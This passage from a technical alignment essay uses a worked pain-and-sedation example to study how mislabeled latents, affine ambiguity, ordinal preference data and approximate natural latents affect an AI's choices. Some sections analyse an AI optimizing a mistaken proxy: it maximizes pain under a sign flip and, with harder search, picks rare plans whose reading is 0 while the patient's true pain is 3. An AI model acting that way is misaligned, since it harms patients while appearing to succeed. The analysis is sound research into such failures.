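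Even with the correct map, the AI has to translate each outcome before averaging. Suppose the recovered scale is $P^3$ and a treatment has an even chance of leaving the patient at pain 0 or pain 3. The recovered values average 13.5. If the AI translates this average back by taking the cube root, it gets about 2.4 and rejects the treatment in favor of an option that guarantees pain 2. If it translates each outcome first, it gets the correct average, 1.5, and accepts the treatment.

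The AI's predictions must also follow the same relabeling as its value function. Suppose pain and sedation have swapped places, so the coordinates are $(S,P)$, and the AI correctly values a low second coordinate when choosing between a painkiller and a stimulant. If its model of the drugs still assumes the original order, it predicts that the painkiller lowers the first coordinate and the stimulant lowers the second, so it gives the stimulant to a patient in pain. Kori and Russo rule this out by requiring that the states, actions, predicted effects and utilities all correspond under one map, and that the encoder and decoder connecting the latents to observations be consistent with each other. The best policies of the two models then correspond.

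If someone uses a wrong translation map $\tilde t$, the AI values the true state $x$ at $U(\tilde t(m(x)))$. This is equivalent to relabeling the patient's own variables by $\sigma=\tilde t\circ m$. For example, mistaking the comfort scale for a pain scale gives $\sigma(P)=3-P$. We can therefore assess a mistaken translation and a rule written on unfamiliar coordinates in the same way, by asking how $\sigma$ affects the AI's choices.

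### Rules written on the recovered coordinates

Suppose someone believes coordinate 1 is pain and tells the AI to minimize it. The patient is at pain 1 and sedation 2. The AI can keep the opioid dose or cut it, and cutting it would take the patient to pain 2 and sedation 0. The patient minds only the pain, so would keep the dose.

| What coordinate 1 really is | Value if the dose stays | Value if the dose is cut | AI's choice |
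|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 1 | 2 | Keep |
| $10P$ | 10 | 20 | Keep |
| $P^3$ | 1 | 8 | Keep |
| $S$, after a swap | 2 | 0 | Cut |
| $3-P$, after a sign flip | 2 | 1 | Cut |

After the swap, the rule minimizes sedation and ignores the pain. After the sign flip, it maximizes pain, and an AI that could reach any state would take the patient to level 3.

A coordinate that mixes two variables can lead to a worse choice. Suppose coordinate 1 is $P-2S$ and a patient starts at pain 3 and sedation 1. One treatment removes all the pain, which lowers the coordinate by 3. Another leaves the pain unchanged and adds two units of sedation, which lowers it by 4. The AI chooses the second because it lowers the coordinate more, leaving the patient at pain 3 and sedation 3, in severe pain and difficult to rouse. A check that varied only the pain would have missed this problem, because the coordinate does fall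 when pain falls.

If the AI has to choose only among pain levels, we can count how many of the 24 relabelings of pain are harmless for different uses:

- If the AI can always reach any level, the painless state must have the lowest label. The other three labels can go anywhere, so 6 relabelings are harmless.
- If the painless state is sometimes out of reach, mild pain must also have the lowest label among the remaining three. That leaves 2.
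- If the AI may have to choose between any two levels, the whole order must be right. Only 1 relabeling is harmless, the one that changes nothing.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction for *policies*, or complete plans of action. Two reward functions may have the same best policies but rank the other policies differently. In all but the smallest environments, a demonstrator who always acts optimally reveals only which policies are best. This is enough for an AI that can find one of the best policies. Skalse and colleagues had pointed out that real learning algorithms often don't find one, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking.

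### Why uncertain outcomes fix the spacing

Cubing keeps the order of the pain levels, so it doesn't affect choices between certain outcomes. It can change choices when outcomes are uncertain. For example, an AI might have to choose between a certain pain level of 2 and an even chance of 0 or 3. On the original scale, the averages are 2 and 1.5, so the gamble is better. On the cubed scale, they are 8 and 13.5, so an AI that minimizes the average chooses the certain pain.

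This example reflects a general result. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that a person whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. In the general form of such a theorem given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, this function is unique up to a *positive affine transformation*. Multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant leaves every choice between gambles the same, but any other change alters at least one.

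Half of this is easy to check. If $W=\alpha U+\beta$ with $\alpha>0$, the expected value of $W$ is $\alpha$ times the expected value of $U$, plus $\beta$, so the two functions rank all gambles the same way.

For the other half, suppose $U$ and $W$ rank all gambles in the same way. Let $a$ be the best state and $b$ the worst. For any state $x$ there is a probability $p$ at which the person is indifferent between having $x$ for certain and a gamble that gives $a$ with probability $p$ and $b$ otherwise. Both functions must agree on this $p$:

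$$U(x)=p\,U(a)+(1-p)\,U(b),\qquad W(x)=p\,W(a)+(1-p)\,W(b).$$

Solving the first equation for $p$ and substituting it into the second gives

$$W(x)=W(b)+\frac{W(a)-W(b)}{U(a)-U(b)}\,\bigl(U(x)-U(b)\bigr).$$

The fraction is positive because both functions rank $a$ above $b$. So $W$ is a positive multiple of $U$ plus a constant.

The probability $p$ also shows how the spacing affects the patient's choices. If the utility function is $-P$, a patient at pain 2 accepts a gamble between no pain and severe pain when the chance of no pain is above one third. If it is $-P^3$, the chance must be above 19/27, or about 70%. Both patients prefer less pain, but a doctor should offer them different treatments.

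### A harmless change of value is not the same as a harmless change of latent

The theorem allows a positive affine change to the utility function itself. It would be a mistake to conclude that every affine map of the latents is harmless, since $P-2S$ is one coordinate of such a map. A relabeling $\sigma$ of the latents leaves all choices between gambles unchanged exactly when

$$U(\sigma(x))=\alpha\,U(x)+\beta\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0.$$

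Which relabelings are harmless therefore depends on the form of the utility function. For $-P$, both stretching the pain scale and shifting its zero point are harmless. For a patient who especially dreads severe pain and has the utility function $-P^2$, stretching is still harmless, but shifting isn't. On the true scale, a guaranteed pain level of 2 has utility $-4$ and an even chance of 0 or 3 has expected utility $-4.5$, so the patient prefers the guaranteed level. If every level on the recovered scale is 1 higher and the AI applies the same formula, the utilities become $-9$ and $-8.5$, and the AI chooses the gamble. Linear ICA leaves the zero point open, so it doesn't determine which option this patient prefers.

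Stretching becomes harmful when utility depends on two latents. A patient with the utility function $-P-S$ prefers pain 2 and sedation 0, with a total of 2, to pain 1 and sedation 2, with a total of 3. If stretching $P$ leads the AI to minimize $10P+S$, the totals become 20 and 12, and it picks the second state. Swapping the two coordinates does not harm this patient, because the utility function weights them equally.

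In tasks that unfold over many steps, even the step-by-step scores may change a good deal without affecting any choice. Suppose an AI receives an extra score of $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ whenever the patient moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\Phi$ is any function of the state, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, is the factor by which each later step counts for less. When we add up the discounted extras, each term cancels with part of the next:

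$$\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\bigr)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The additions sum to an amount that depends only on the starting state, which the AI can't change. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between gambles over whole courses of events determine the reward except for a positive scale factor, additions of this kind where $\Phi$ is the same at every possible starting state, and rewards for events that can never happen. The scale factor and the additions together are the positive affine transformations of the total reward, spread over the individual steps.

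### Preference data that leave out the spacing

Developers of language models face the spacing problem when they train on people's preferences. They usually show an annotator two responses and record which one the annotator prefers. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method using only such records can always select the most preferred of the available models. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, worth 100, while another makes small improvements in style on two other questions, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far better overall.

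These trade-offs arise in training. In one run with a standard method, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples and found that 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start, even though the overall loss fell. The method traded performance on some examples for performance on others without any data on which mattered more.

It might seem that the strength of a preference shows in how consistently people express it. Skalse and colleagues show that this works under a common assumption about human error, in which the chance of preferring outcome 1 to outcome 2 is

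$$\frac{e^{\beta G_1}}{e^{\beta G_1}+e^{\beta G_2}},$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the values of the outcomes and $\beta$ is the person's reliability. With $\beta=1$, a patient would choose pain 1 over pain 2 about 73% of the time and pain 0 over pain 2 about 88% of the time. The odds in the two cases are $e$ and $e^2$, which shows that the second gap is twice as large. A patient who never made mistakes would choose the lower pain every time and reveal only the order. Noisy answers can therefore contain more information than perfect ones, but only if the errors follow the formula exactly and we see the same comparison many times.

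Whitfill and Slocum dispute both conditions. Most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair. People also reject both obvious spelling mistakes and dangerous medical advice almost unanimously, so the formula treats the two as equally important. To measure strength of preference directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay for the better response, and collected answers for over 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these answers predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. This shows that the stated payments contain information the choices lack, but it is weaker evidence that they measure what people value, because the test scored both models on predicting payments. Whitfill and Slocum's proof that such data suffice also assumes an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person.

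When several people are involved, even the scale factor that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves open can change the decision. Suppose a nurse can reduce one patient's pain by two levels or another's by one. The total utility is higher if the nurse helps the first patient, but multiplying the second patient's utility by three reverses this without changing either patient's own choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) similarly notes that comparisons don't identify the response with the highest total welfare, although a model trained on them may still come close.

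### An ambiguity can become harmful when the situation changes

A test showing that an ambiguity is harmless applies only to the situation tested. Suppose doing nothing leaves a patient at pain 1, while a drug leads to pain 0 or pain 2 with equal probability. With utility $-P$, both options have an expected value of $-1$. A second reward function absurdly scores pain 0 after the drug as $-4$ and pain 2 after the drug as $+2$. The drug's expected value is still $-1$, so no behavior on the ward would distinguish this function from the true one.

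If the hospital then buys a better version of the drug, which leads to pain 0 in 90% of cases, the two reward functions rank giving the drug and doing nothing differently. Under the true one, giving the drug is now worth $-0.2$, which is better than doing nothing. Under the absurd one, giving the drug is worth $-3.4$, and an AI that had learned this reward function would withhold the drug.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change in how actions lead to outcomes, even one that affects only a single state. Under the standard models of how people act on their rewards, some reward functions that fit the original behavior equally well differ after such a change by the maximum amount on a scale tied to the worst-case loss. Changing how heavily the AI discounts the future has the same effect in almost all environments. The result for changed outcomes assumes that the reward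 can vary with the action and the next state. If we know that the reward depends only on the patient's current state, as $-P$ does, the absurd alternative in the example is ruled out.

The three-step test therefore needs both a value function and a range of situations to be stated. In the table below, "yes" means that the recovered coordinates are harmless for that use. In the first four columns of answers, the patient minds only pain. The first column uses a correct translation map, and the next three use the rule "minimize coordinate 1". In the last column, the patient minds pain and sedation equally, all outcomes are certain, and the rule is "minimize the sum of the coordinates". Mixtures such as $P-2S$ pass the test of reaching the best state only because the patient in the first four columns doesn't mind sedation. When every state is available, minimizing $P-2S$ gives pain 0 and sedation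 3.

| Recovered coordinates | Value function translated | Reach the best of all 16 states | Choose between certain outcomes | Choose between gambles | Pain and sedation both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(P+1,\;S)$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $(10P,\;S)$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| $(P^3,\;S)$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| $(P,\;S)$ with the labels for pain 2 and 3 exchanged | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
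| $(3-P,\;S)$ | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| $(S,\;P)$ | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| $(P+S,\;P-S)$ | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| $(P-2S,\;S)$ | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The single number $4S+P$ | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| $P+S$ alone | No, pain is lost | Yes | No | No | Yes |

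## Judging a match that is only approximate

In the tests so far, we assumed that the recovered latent matches the person's own exactly, up to some class of relabelings. Real matches are approximate. For example, even rare typing errors leave the two hospital records without an exact natural latent. So we need to know how much a small error in a theorem's conditions weakens its conclusion, and how much a small error in the latent can harm the person.

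### The bound for approximate natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell measure both conditions in bits. The mediation error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the conditional mutual information $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$, the average number of bits that one observable still gives about the other once we know $\Lambda$. The redundancy error $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the larger of $H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda'\mid X_2)$. In the exact theorem, a mediator $\Lambda$ determines every redundant variable $\Lambda'$. The approximate version is

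$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}} .$$

Their proof uses diagrams, but a few lines of algebra give the same result:

$$\begin{aligned}H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)&=I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda,X_1)\\&\le I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)\\&\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_2)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_1).\end{aligned}$$

The first line splits the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ into the part that knowing $X_1$ would remove and the part that would remain. The last line holds because any information $X_1$ carries about $\Lambda'$ is either also information about $X_2$ or is about something that $X_2$ leaves uncertain.

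If two latents are both approximately natural, the bound applies in each direction, so each has low entropy given the other. The proven bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two observables instead of 1,000.

In the worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. Let $\Lambda'$ be the median of the first batch. The first batch determines $\Lambda'$ exactly, and the second nearly determines it, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty. The bound is $0+2\times0.058$, or about 0.12 bits.

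The 0.058 bits come almost entirely from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt only if the bias is that close to one half. This happens about 6% of the time and leaves roughly one bit of doubt.

The factor of 2 is unnecessary here because only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero. Adding the errors separately, as in the algebra above, gives a tighter bound of 0.058 bits, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise. This is fairly close to the true uncertainty about the median given the bias, which is about 0.041 bits by direct calculation.

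A low conditional entropy $H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)$ also means that the most likely value of $\Lambda'$ given $\Lambda$ is usually the right one. A footnote to *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether this follows, but it can be proved as follows. If the most likely value has probability $m$, the entropy is at least $-\log_2 m$, which is at least $(1-m)/\ln 2$. Averaged over the values of $\Lambda$, the best guess is therefore wrong with probability at most $0.7\,H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)$. When someone guesses Carol's first median from her second batch, this bound is 4%, and the actual error rate is about 1.8%.

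### From noisy latents to deterministic ones

The bound covers latents that each observable nearly determines. A stochastic natural latent, which may also contain noise, need not satisfy this condition. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work gave the example of a bathroom where the temperature affects whether the mirror fogs and whether you have goose pimples. Once you know whether the mirror is fogged, checking for goose pimples gives you almost no more information about the temperature, and vice versa. But neither observation determines the temperature. If the mirror fogs at about the same temperature at which goose pimples disappear, each observation does determine a cruder variable, namely which side of that threshold the temperature is on.

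In the exact case, every stochastic natural latent contains a deterministic one in this way. For approximate latents, the question is whether some constant $C$ makes the following true for every pair of observables with finitely many values. For any latent $\Lambda$, there is a function $\Gamma$ of the observables with

$$\begin{aligned}&I(X_1;X_2\mid\Gamma)+H(\Gamma\mid X_1)+H(\Gamma\mid X_2)\\&\qquad\le C\,\bigl[I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)+I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)\bigr].\end{aligned}$$

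The left-hand side is the total error of $\Gamma$ as a deterministic natural latent, and the bracket is the total error of $\Lambda$ as a stochastic one.

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) announced a proof, with a factor of 9, after four months of work and a bounty. The proof's first step was to draw a new value of the latent from its distribution given one observable. The resampled latent satisfies one redundancy condition exactly. The proof relied on an earlier result that resampling increases the error in the other redundancy condition by at most a fixed factor.

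That earlier result was false. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen were trying to improve the bound when they found the flaw, after about 20 hours of working through the proof (*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, 2026). An approximation in the proof ignored a term that doesn't always shrink. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until the error grew without limit.

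They still believed the theorem itself. In a long numerical search over observables with two or three values, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one. Two kinds of deterministic latent are always available. A constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error of $I(X_1;X_2)$, while a copy of $X_1$ mediates perfectly and has only the error $H(X_1\mid X_2)$. They hoped to finish the proof by showing that no stochastic latent can do much better than the best of these, but a reader pointed out that this fails. If two long strings share their first half and are otherwise independent, the shared half is an exact natural latent, but the constant and the copies all have large errors.

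Lorell completed a correct proof in August 2026, after about a month of using language models to write it in Lean. It established the theorem with $C=1{,}771$. The proof also settled a formal statement of the conjecture that another researcher had written independently. Later work, also done largely with language models, lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96. An example shows that $C$ must be at least about 1.95, so the numerical searches had missed the worst case. A version of the theorem also holds for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number.

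The theorem extends uniqueness to latents that are easy to find but noisy. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* notes that one can test a dataset for stochastic natural latents by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Such a latent isn't unique, and Wentworth and Lorell say that an earlier paper of theirs suffered because everything in it needed a caveat about this. If we find a noisy latent with total error $s$, the theorem provides a $\Gamma$ with total error at most $Cs$. By the bound above, any mediator with mediation error $\epsilon$ then determines $\Gamma$ to within $\epsilon+Cs$ bits.

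How useful the theorem is depends on $C$. The two hospital records share 4 bits, two for pain and two for sedation, so a constant latent has an error of 4 bits, and the theorem adds nothing unless it guarantees a smaller one. With $C=1{,}771$, the noisy latent's error has to be below 0.0023 bits. With $C=96$, it has to be below 0.042 bits, and if the smallest valid $C$ turned out to be 2, any error below 2 bits would be enough. A researcher who estimates these errors from data may well be unable to confirm that one is below 0.0023 bits, since sampling error alone may be larger. The known proof also gives no practical way to find $\Gamma$.

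The theorem limits only the sum of the three errors. If $\Gamma$ must also mediate at least as well as $\Lambda$, its redundancy errors can't be bounded by any fixed multiple of $\Lambda$'s. Suppose each observable is a fair bit and the two agree 99% of the time. Let $\Lambda$ equal $X_1$ with probability 1%, independently of both bits, and otherwise be blank. Its redundancy errors total only 0.0008 bits, and it mediates slightly better than a constant does, so $\Gamma$ can't be constant. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.08 bits, 100 times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the probability of a blank approaches 1.

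### When two agents' predictions only nearly agree

All these bounds assume that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the two observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that we can't simply relax this. It measures how far apart two distributions are by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P[x]\log_2\frac{P[x]}{Q[x]},$$

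which is the average number of bits of evidence for $P$ over $Q$ that an observation provides when $P$ is true.

Let $X_1$ be a random million-bit message that someone sends down a cable, and let $X_2$ be what comes out at the other end. Alice is almost sure that the cable works and $X_2=X_1$. Bob is almost sure that the cable is broken and $X_2$ is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$, about one in a quadrillion.

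One message provides about 50 bits of evidence whether Alice or Bob is right, because it has to overcome odds of $2^{50}$ to 1. The two distributions are therefore about 50 bits apart in each direction. For Alice, the message is an approximate natural latent. It mediates exactly, and its only error comes from the $2^{-50}$ chance that one end carries no information about the million bits at the other. That error is about $10^6\times2^{-50}$, or a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is an approximate natural latent with an error of about the same size. Both latents are therefore very close to exact, but Alice's contains a million bits about the observables and Bob's contains none.

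If the message in the example has $n$ bits and the other view has probability $2^{-m}$, the latents have errors of about $n2^{-m}$ and differ by $n$ bits, while the distributions are about $m$ bits apart. With $m=2\log_2 n$, the errors are about $1/n$, so they shrink as $n$ grows, while the difference between the latents grows exponentially with the distance between the distributions. No bound that depends only on those errors and the KL divergence can therefore keep the latents close for distributions like these.

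*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* offers a partial remedy, which is to use the natural latent constructed by resampling each observable from its distribution given the other. For Alice, this latent nearly always contains the message, and for Bob it is nearly always noise, so the two latents still differ by about a million bits. But Alice and Bob now agree much better about what each value of the latent would imply. If a value contains a matching pair of messages, for example, even Bob takes it as evidence that the cable works. Given the latent, their distributions over the observables differ by only about 100 bits on average. A general version of this bound includes a factor equal to the number of observables, so it is useful only when there are few of them.

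Several readers doubted that there was anything to fix. One said that Alice and Bob live in very different worlds, and that two agents who learned from slightly different data would not usually differ in this way. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep two hypotheses about the cable, each with its own latent, and shift its confidence between them. A third compared the case to a decisive experiment, whose result can take only a few bits to report but still change which concepts scientists use.

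These replies are convincing in the cable example, where Alice and Bob disagree about whether there is anything for a latent to explain, and one message would settle it. The replies are less convincing for parts of the world that neither agent has observed. A patient and an AI may agree closely about ordinary wards, while each gives a tiny probability to what the other expects in some unfamiliar situation. Evidence from ordinary wards would then not show whether their latents match in that situation.

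### Identifiability when the fit is imperfect

Identifiability theorems have a similar weakness. They assume that the true process belongs exactly to the model class and that the learner knows the data distribution exactly. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) showed that some of these theorems give no useful guarantee when the assumptions are even slightly wrong.

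The problem arises when a restricted class of mixing functions can approximate functions outside the class as closely as we like. Piecewise linear functions, which are made of flat pieces, are an example. If the latents are Gaussian and the mixing function is piecewise linear, a theorem shows that the latents can be recovered up to an affine map. But with enough small pieces, a piecewise linear function can approximate any continuous function, including those the theorem's assumptions exclude.

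Suppose pain and sedation are independent standard Gaussians, and plot each patient as a point with the average patient at the center. Rotate each point about the center by 30 degrees for every standard deviation of distance from it. The distribution of points is circularly symmetric, so this doesn't change it. Patients near the center barely move, but a patient three standard deviations out turns by 90 degrees, which exchanges pain for sedation up to a sign. A piecewise-linear function can approximate this transformation so closely that we couldn't distinguish the resulting distribution from the original with any realistic amount of data.

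Buchholz and Schölkopf ran a similar experiment with a variational autoencoder. They generated data with a piecewise-linear swirl of two Gaussian latents and started training from the correct solution. The network moved away from it and converged to a rotation or reflection of the data. In theory the swirl was identifiable up to a linear map, but the signal in the data was too weak to overcome the network's bias toward simple functions.

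They also found a class that does hold up. A *local isometry* is a function that preserves small distances, as when someone rolls up a sheet of paper without stretching it. An earlier theorem had shown that if the latents are independent and non-Gaussian and the mixing function is a local isometry, we can recover the latents up to their order and signs. Buchholz and Schölkopf let the mixing function $f$ stretch distances slightly, and write $\Theta(f)$ for the average amount of stretching. In a simplified form, their result is

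$$\text{MCC}\;\ge\;1-C\,\Theta(f)^2 .$$

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each recovered latent with a true one, using the pairing that gives the highest average absolute correlation, and reports that average. It equals 1 if the match is perfect up to order and scale. Because the MCC ignores signs, a score of 1 is also compatible with recovering the comfort scale $3-P$ in place of pain. The guarantee requires the learner to choose a solution that stretches distances as little as possible, because other solutions that fit the data equally well can be arbitrarily bad. The constant $C$ depends on the latents' distribution and the dimensions but not on $f$, and the guarantee is empty if $\Theta(f)$ is large.

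*Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) finds that the recovery of groups of latents remains exact as long as the error in the assumed structure stays below a threshold. Above that threshold, the natural measure of recovery error is the distance $\varepsilon$ between the recovered latents and the nearest answer that the exact theorem would allow. Bounding $\varepsilon$ requires that different latent states give clearly different distributions of data.

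Imperfect training is a separate source of error. For the LeJEPA method, Klindt and colleagues proved a bound that one can work out with numbers. Suppose the training loss is $\delta$ above its minimum and the covariance of the representation $h(z)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the standard one. Then some rotation or reflection $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\|h(z)-Qz\|^2\le D+(\varepsilon+D)^2,\qquad D=\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)},$$

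where $\rho$ is again the correlation between successive values of a latent. With two latents, $\rho=0.9$ and a perfect covariance, the minimum loss is 0.4. If training stops 2.5% above that, $\delta$ is 0.01, $D$ is 0.056, and the mean squared error is at most 0.059. The two latents have a total variance of 2, so the error is at most about 3% of it. Klindt and colleagues say that the loss is the hard part in practice and that getting the covariance right costs almost nothing.

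This bound keeps the average error small, but it would still allow one case in a million to be wrong by about 240 standard deviations, provided the others were nearly perfect.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models that make nearly the same predictions but have dissimilar representations. Each model gives every input a vector $\mathbf f(x)$ and every label a vector $\mathbf g(y)$, and assigns each label a probability proportional to $\exp(\mathbf f(x)\cdot\mathbf g(y))$. If two models of this form make exactly the same predictions and their vectors are varied enough, their representations are the same up to a linear map. But as the vectors get longer, the models become nearly certain of their answers, and the KL divergence between two models can go to zero while their vectors remain arranged quite differently.

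For example, suppose there are five diagnoses, and one network arranges their vectors around a circle in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, while a second uses the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. In both networks, each input's vector points in the same direction as the vector for its correct diagnosis. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Yet if the largest dot product is 20, both networks give the correct diagnosis a probability of about 99.9998%, and their predictions differ by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. The only evidence of a network's arrangement is in the tiny probabilities it gives to wrong diagnoses.

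A researcher can also train the same model several times and compare the resulting representations with each other. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) calls a representation *statistically near-identifiable* if independent training runs produce the same one up to a map from a simple class and a small error. The class might contain all invertible linear maps, or only rotations, reflections and shifts. This definition doesn't require a true latent, but the runs can agree and still all differ from what the person cares about.

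### Why a few bits of error don't bound the error in value

Conditional entropy weights cases by how often they occur, so it can be tiny even when the latent is badly wrong in a small group. Suppose a latent has a redundancy error of 0.001 bits across a whole hospital. This overall error is at least the average of the wards' errors, weighted by number of patients, so the error on a ward with one in a thousand of the patients could be as much as 1 bit.

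The patient's loss depends on the stakes as well as the frequency. The calculations in the rest of this section are new and don't come from the works cited.

In this example, every patient must get one of two drugs. A unit of value is one pain level for one hour, and a death is as bad as a million units. For ordinary patients, drug A relieves 0.3 units more pain than drug B. But one patient in a million has a reaction that comes in two equally common forms. In the first, drug A is fatal and drug B is safe, and in the second it is the other way around.

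Suppose an AI's latent matches the patient's own perfectly, except that it has a single value for both forms of the reaction. In one case in a million, the AI is missing one bit, so the conditional entropy is

$$H(\Lambda_{\text{patient}}\mid\Lambda_{\text{AI}})=10^{-6}\times1\text{ bit}=0.000001\text{ bits}.$$

Whichever drug the AI gives, it kills half the patients with the reaction. The average loss per patient is

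$$10^{-6}\times\tfrac12\times1{,}000{,}000=0.5\text{ units}.$$

By comparison, giving every ordinary patient the wrong drug would lose only 0.3 units per patient. A millionth of a bit therefore accounts for more than 60% of what is at stake in the choice of drug.

Merging a rare state with a common one raises a latent's conditional entropy only slightly. If the rare state has a probability of one in a million, the conditional entropy is about 21 millionths of a bit, far below what a researcher would notice in a sample of a few thousand patients.

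We can bound the average loss if we also know $V$, the largest loss a wrong choice can cause in any one state. If the conditional entropy is $\epsilon$ bits, the best guess at the patient's state is wrong with probability at most $0.7\epsilon$, so acting on that guess loses at most $0.7\epsilon V$ on average. In the example this bound is 0.7 units, not far above the actual loss of 0.5. To keep the loss below 0.01 units, the patient would need a latent with an error below about 14 billionths of a bit. If there is no limit on how bad an outcome can be, no error above zero is small enough to keep the loss below a given level.

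Even this bound assumes that states keep occurring as often as they did when the error was measured, and an AI that optimizes changes how often they occur. Suppose the AI's pain reading is correct except in one state, where a drug leaves a patient in severe pain and unable to show it, so the true level is 3 but the reading is 0. If this happens to one patient in a million and the four pain levels are otherwise equally common, the uncertainty about the pain level given the reading is about 19 millionths of a bit.

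Now suppose the AI searches for the treatment plan with the lowest reading, and no ordinary plan can bring the patient's pain below 1. One plan in a million leads to the faulty state. If the AI examines $n$ plans at random, the chance that it finds at least one faulty plan, and so chooses one, is $1-(1-10^{-6})^n$.

| Plans examined | Chance of choosing a faulty plan | Average reading | Average true pain |
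|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 1.002 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.905 | 1.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.37 | 2.26 |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 2.99 |

As the AI searches harder, the reading improves but the patient's pain gets worse. An AI that examines only 1,000 plans does almost no harm with the same latent, so how good a match has to be depends on how hard the AI will optimize. Making an event of probability $p$ certain requires moving the distribution of outcomes by $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of KL divergence, which is only about 20 bits for a one-in-a-million event. The 50 bits between Alice and Bob have the same explanation, since each would need that many to become convinced of a possibility they had given a probability of $2^{-50}$.

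Measuring the conditional entropy again after the AI has acted wouldn't reveal the problem. Once the AI chooses a faulty plan for every such patient, the reading is always 0 and the pain is always 3. Both are constant, so each determines the other and the conditional entropy is zero.

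## Measuring which ambiguity trained models show

Conditional entropy is one of several scores that researchers use to compare latents. Each score compares two sets of latent values for the same inputs. If the data come from a simulation, one set can be the true latents, and the score measures how well the model recovered them. If both sets come from trained networks, the score measures only how well the networks agree. Every score ignores some differences, so even a perfect score establishes agreement only up to some class of maps.

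### What each score ignores

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) averages the absolute correlations between paired latents, so it doesn't change when latents are reordered, rescaled or flipped in sign. A rank-based version also stays the same when a latent is transformed by any strictly increasing or decreasing function.

Linear $R^2$ is the share of each true latent's variance that a linear prediction from all the recovered coordinates can explain, averaged over the latents. Recovered coordinates that are an invertible affine mixing of the true latents get a perfect score. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* follows the usual practice of reporting the MCC when a theorem guarantees recovery of individual latents and $R^2$ when it guarantees recovery of only a group of them.

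Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, use five scores to show where a match fails. They train a *probe*, a small predictor, to work out the true latents from the recovered coordinates, and then ask:

- *Disentanglement* (D): does each coordinate help to predict only one latent?
- *Completeness* (C): does each latent need only one coordinate?
- *Informativeness* (I): how accurate is the best probe?
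- *Explicitness* (E): how simple can a probe be and still do well?
- *Size* (S): how many latents are there for each coordinate?

For example, if $q_{ij}$ is the share of coordinate $i$'s importance that goes to latent $j$, and there are $K$ latents, the coordinate's disentanglement is

$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}q_{ij}\log_K q_{ij}.$$

A coordinate's disentanglement score (D) is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one latent and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Eastwood and colleagues connect D and the scores for completeness (C), informativeness (I) and explicitness (E) to the classes of ambiguity. If I and E are both 1, the latents match up to an invertible linear map. If D, C and I are all 1, they match up to order and elementwise reparametrization. If E is also 1, they match up to order and sign in standard units. The last two results require as many coordinates as latents, and a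 measure of importance that is zero only for coordinates the probe doesn't use.

Conditional entropy ignores the most, since it is zero in both directions for every one-to-one relabeling.

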